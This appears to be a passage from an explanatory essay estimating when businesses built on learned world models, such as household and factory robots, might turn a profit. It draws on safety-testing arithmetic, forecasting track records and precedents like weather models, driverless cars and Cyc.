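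Testing also takes time, however good the model is. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures someone less than once in 10,000 hours, a developer needs about 30,000 hours of operation without an injury (3 ÷ 0.0001). A hundred robots working day and night can do this in 12.5 days. If the limit is one death in 10 million hours, the same robots need 34 years.

The wait therefore depends heavily on where the robot works. In a fenced-off part of a factory, a robot can drop things without hurting anyone, and the owner can measure within weeks whether it saves money. In a home with small children, the developer has to rule out even very rare accidents. Customers may accept a household robot before anyone has proved it safe, but one serious accident could then close the business, as happened to Cruise's robotaxi business.

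### Reasons to expect a short one

Nobody has to enter a learned model's contents by hand. Cyc needed 2,000 person-years of work, while Meta's robot arms needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings on top of ordinary video. LeCun argues that video holds far more of what a machine needs than text does. In July he told a Paris audience that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot has from text (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). If he is right, developers already have most of the data they need, whereas driverless car companies had to collect their own. But recordings that include a robot's commands are still scarce.

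AI systems also speed up the research. They already write much of the code at the leading AI companies. Suppose half of a ten-year programme is work on computers and half is trials with real machines, and AI makes the computer work five times as fast. The programme then takes six years. At 25% a year, the required return on $1 billion falls from $9.3 billion to $3.8 billion. The trials still take five years, so the programme can't be shorter than that unless developers also shorten the trials, for example by testing fewer versions on real robots.

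Another reason to expect faster progress is that recent forecasts about AI have tended to be too conservative. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". He found that the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July.

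Investors in world models want to predict revenue, so this is better evidence than a list of improved test scores, though it comes mostly from language models. A customer can start using a chatbot within a minute, whereas a robot has to be manufactured, delivered and insured. A robot's mistakes can also break things, while a chatbot's user can usually notice a bad answer before acting on it. Todd also found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, which is a reason to discount LeCun's "soon". The outside forecasters' errors suggest that FutureSearch's date may be too late.

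### Are the old programmes a fair comparison?

Forecasters often start from a *comparison class*, a set of similar past cases, and ask how long those took. This guards against assuming the present case is special, but the answer depends on which cases they include, and the cases below vary too widely for an average to mean much. Learned weather models went from beating a leading physics-based forecast to daily use at the US hurricane center in two years. The first computer forecasts took five years to become a daily service, driverless cars took 15 years to go from crossing a desert to carrying the public, and Cyc never reached its goal.

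The payoff date also depends on the starting point. If robots that act on learned world models also need 15 years, they would pay off in 2033 counting from Ha and Schmidhuber's video-game program in 2018, or in 2040 counting from Meta's robot arms in 2025. On the figures above, investors who put in $1 billion in 2026 would need to get back about $4.8 billion in the first case and $23 billion in the second.

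The cases are not a random sample either. People write histories of famous, expensive programmes, and a programme often becomes famous because it was late. Software that succeeded quickly, such as card fraud detection, attracts fewer historians. Small companies that failed quietly are also missing, so the bias runs in both directions.

Cyc is a poor guide to how fast a learned model can improve, because most of the project's time went into writing rules by hand. Its more relevant lesson is the danger of an open-ended goal. Cyc's staff could never say how much common sense was enough, and a company trying to build a general model of the physical world may have the same trouble deciding when it has finished.

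Learned weather models are the most encouraging precedent, and the comparison suits some industrial uses well. Many factories have years of sensor records, their machines obey fairly stable rules, and an engineer can check a prediction before acting on it. If AMI or a competitor builds a model for such a plant, the model could plausibly earn money between 2027 and 2031. However, the weather models had a public archive covering decades, and few factories have records as complete or are willing to share them with a supplier.

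A robot that works unsupervised in people's homes has more in common with a driverless taxi, because its worst mistakes are also rare and serious. It may take less time to develop than the taxi did, because its developers start with much better models and some can practise in factories first. The mid-2030s is a reasonable guess for a profitable business, but there are too few precedents to rule out 2030 or 2045. If it takes until 2041, the investors who put $1.03 billion into AMI in March 2026 will need about $29 billion back, and the company will almost certainly have had to earn money from something else before then.
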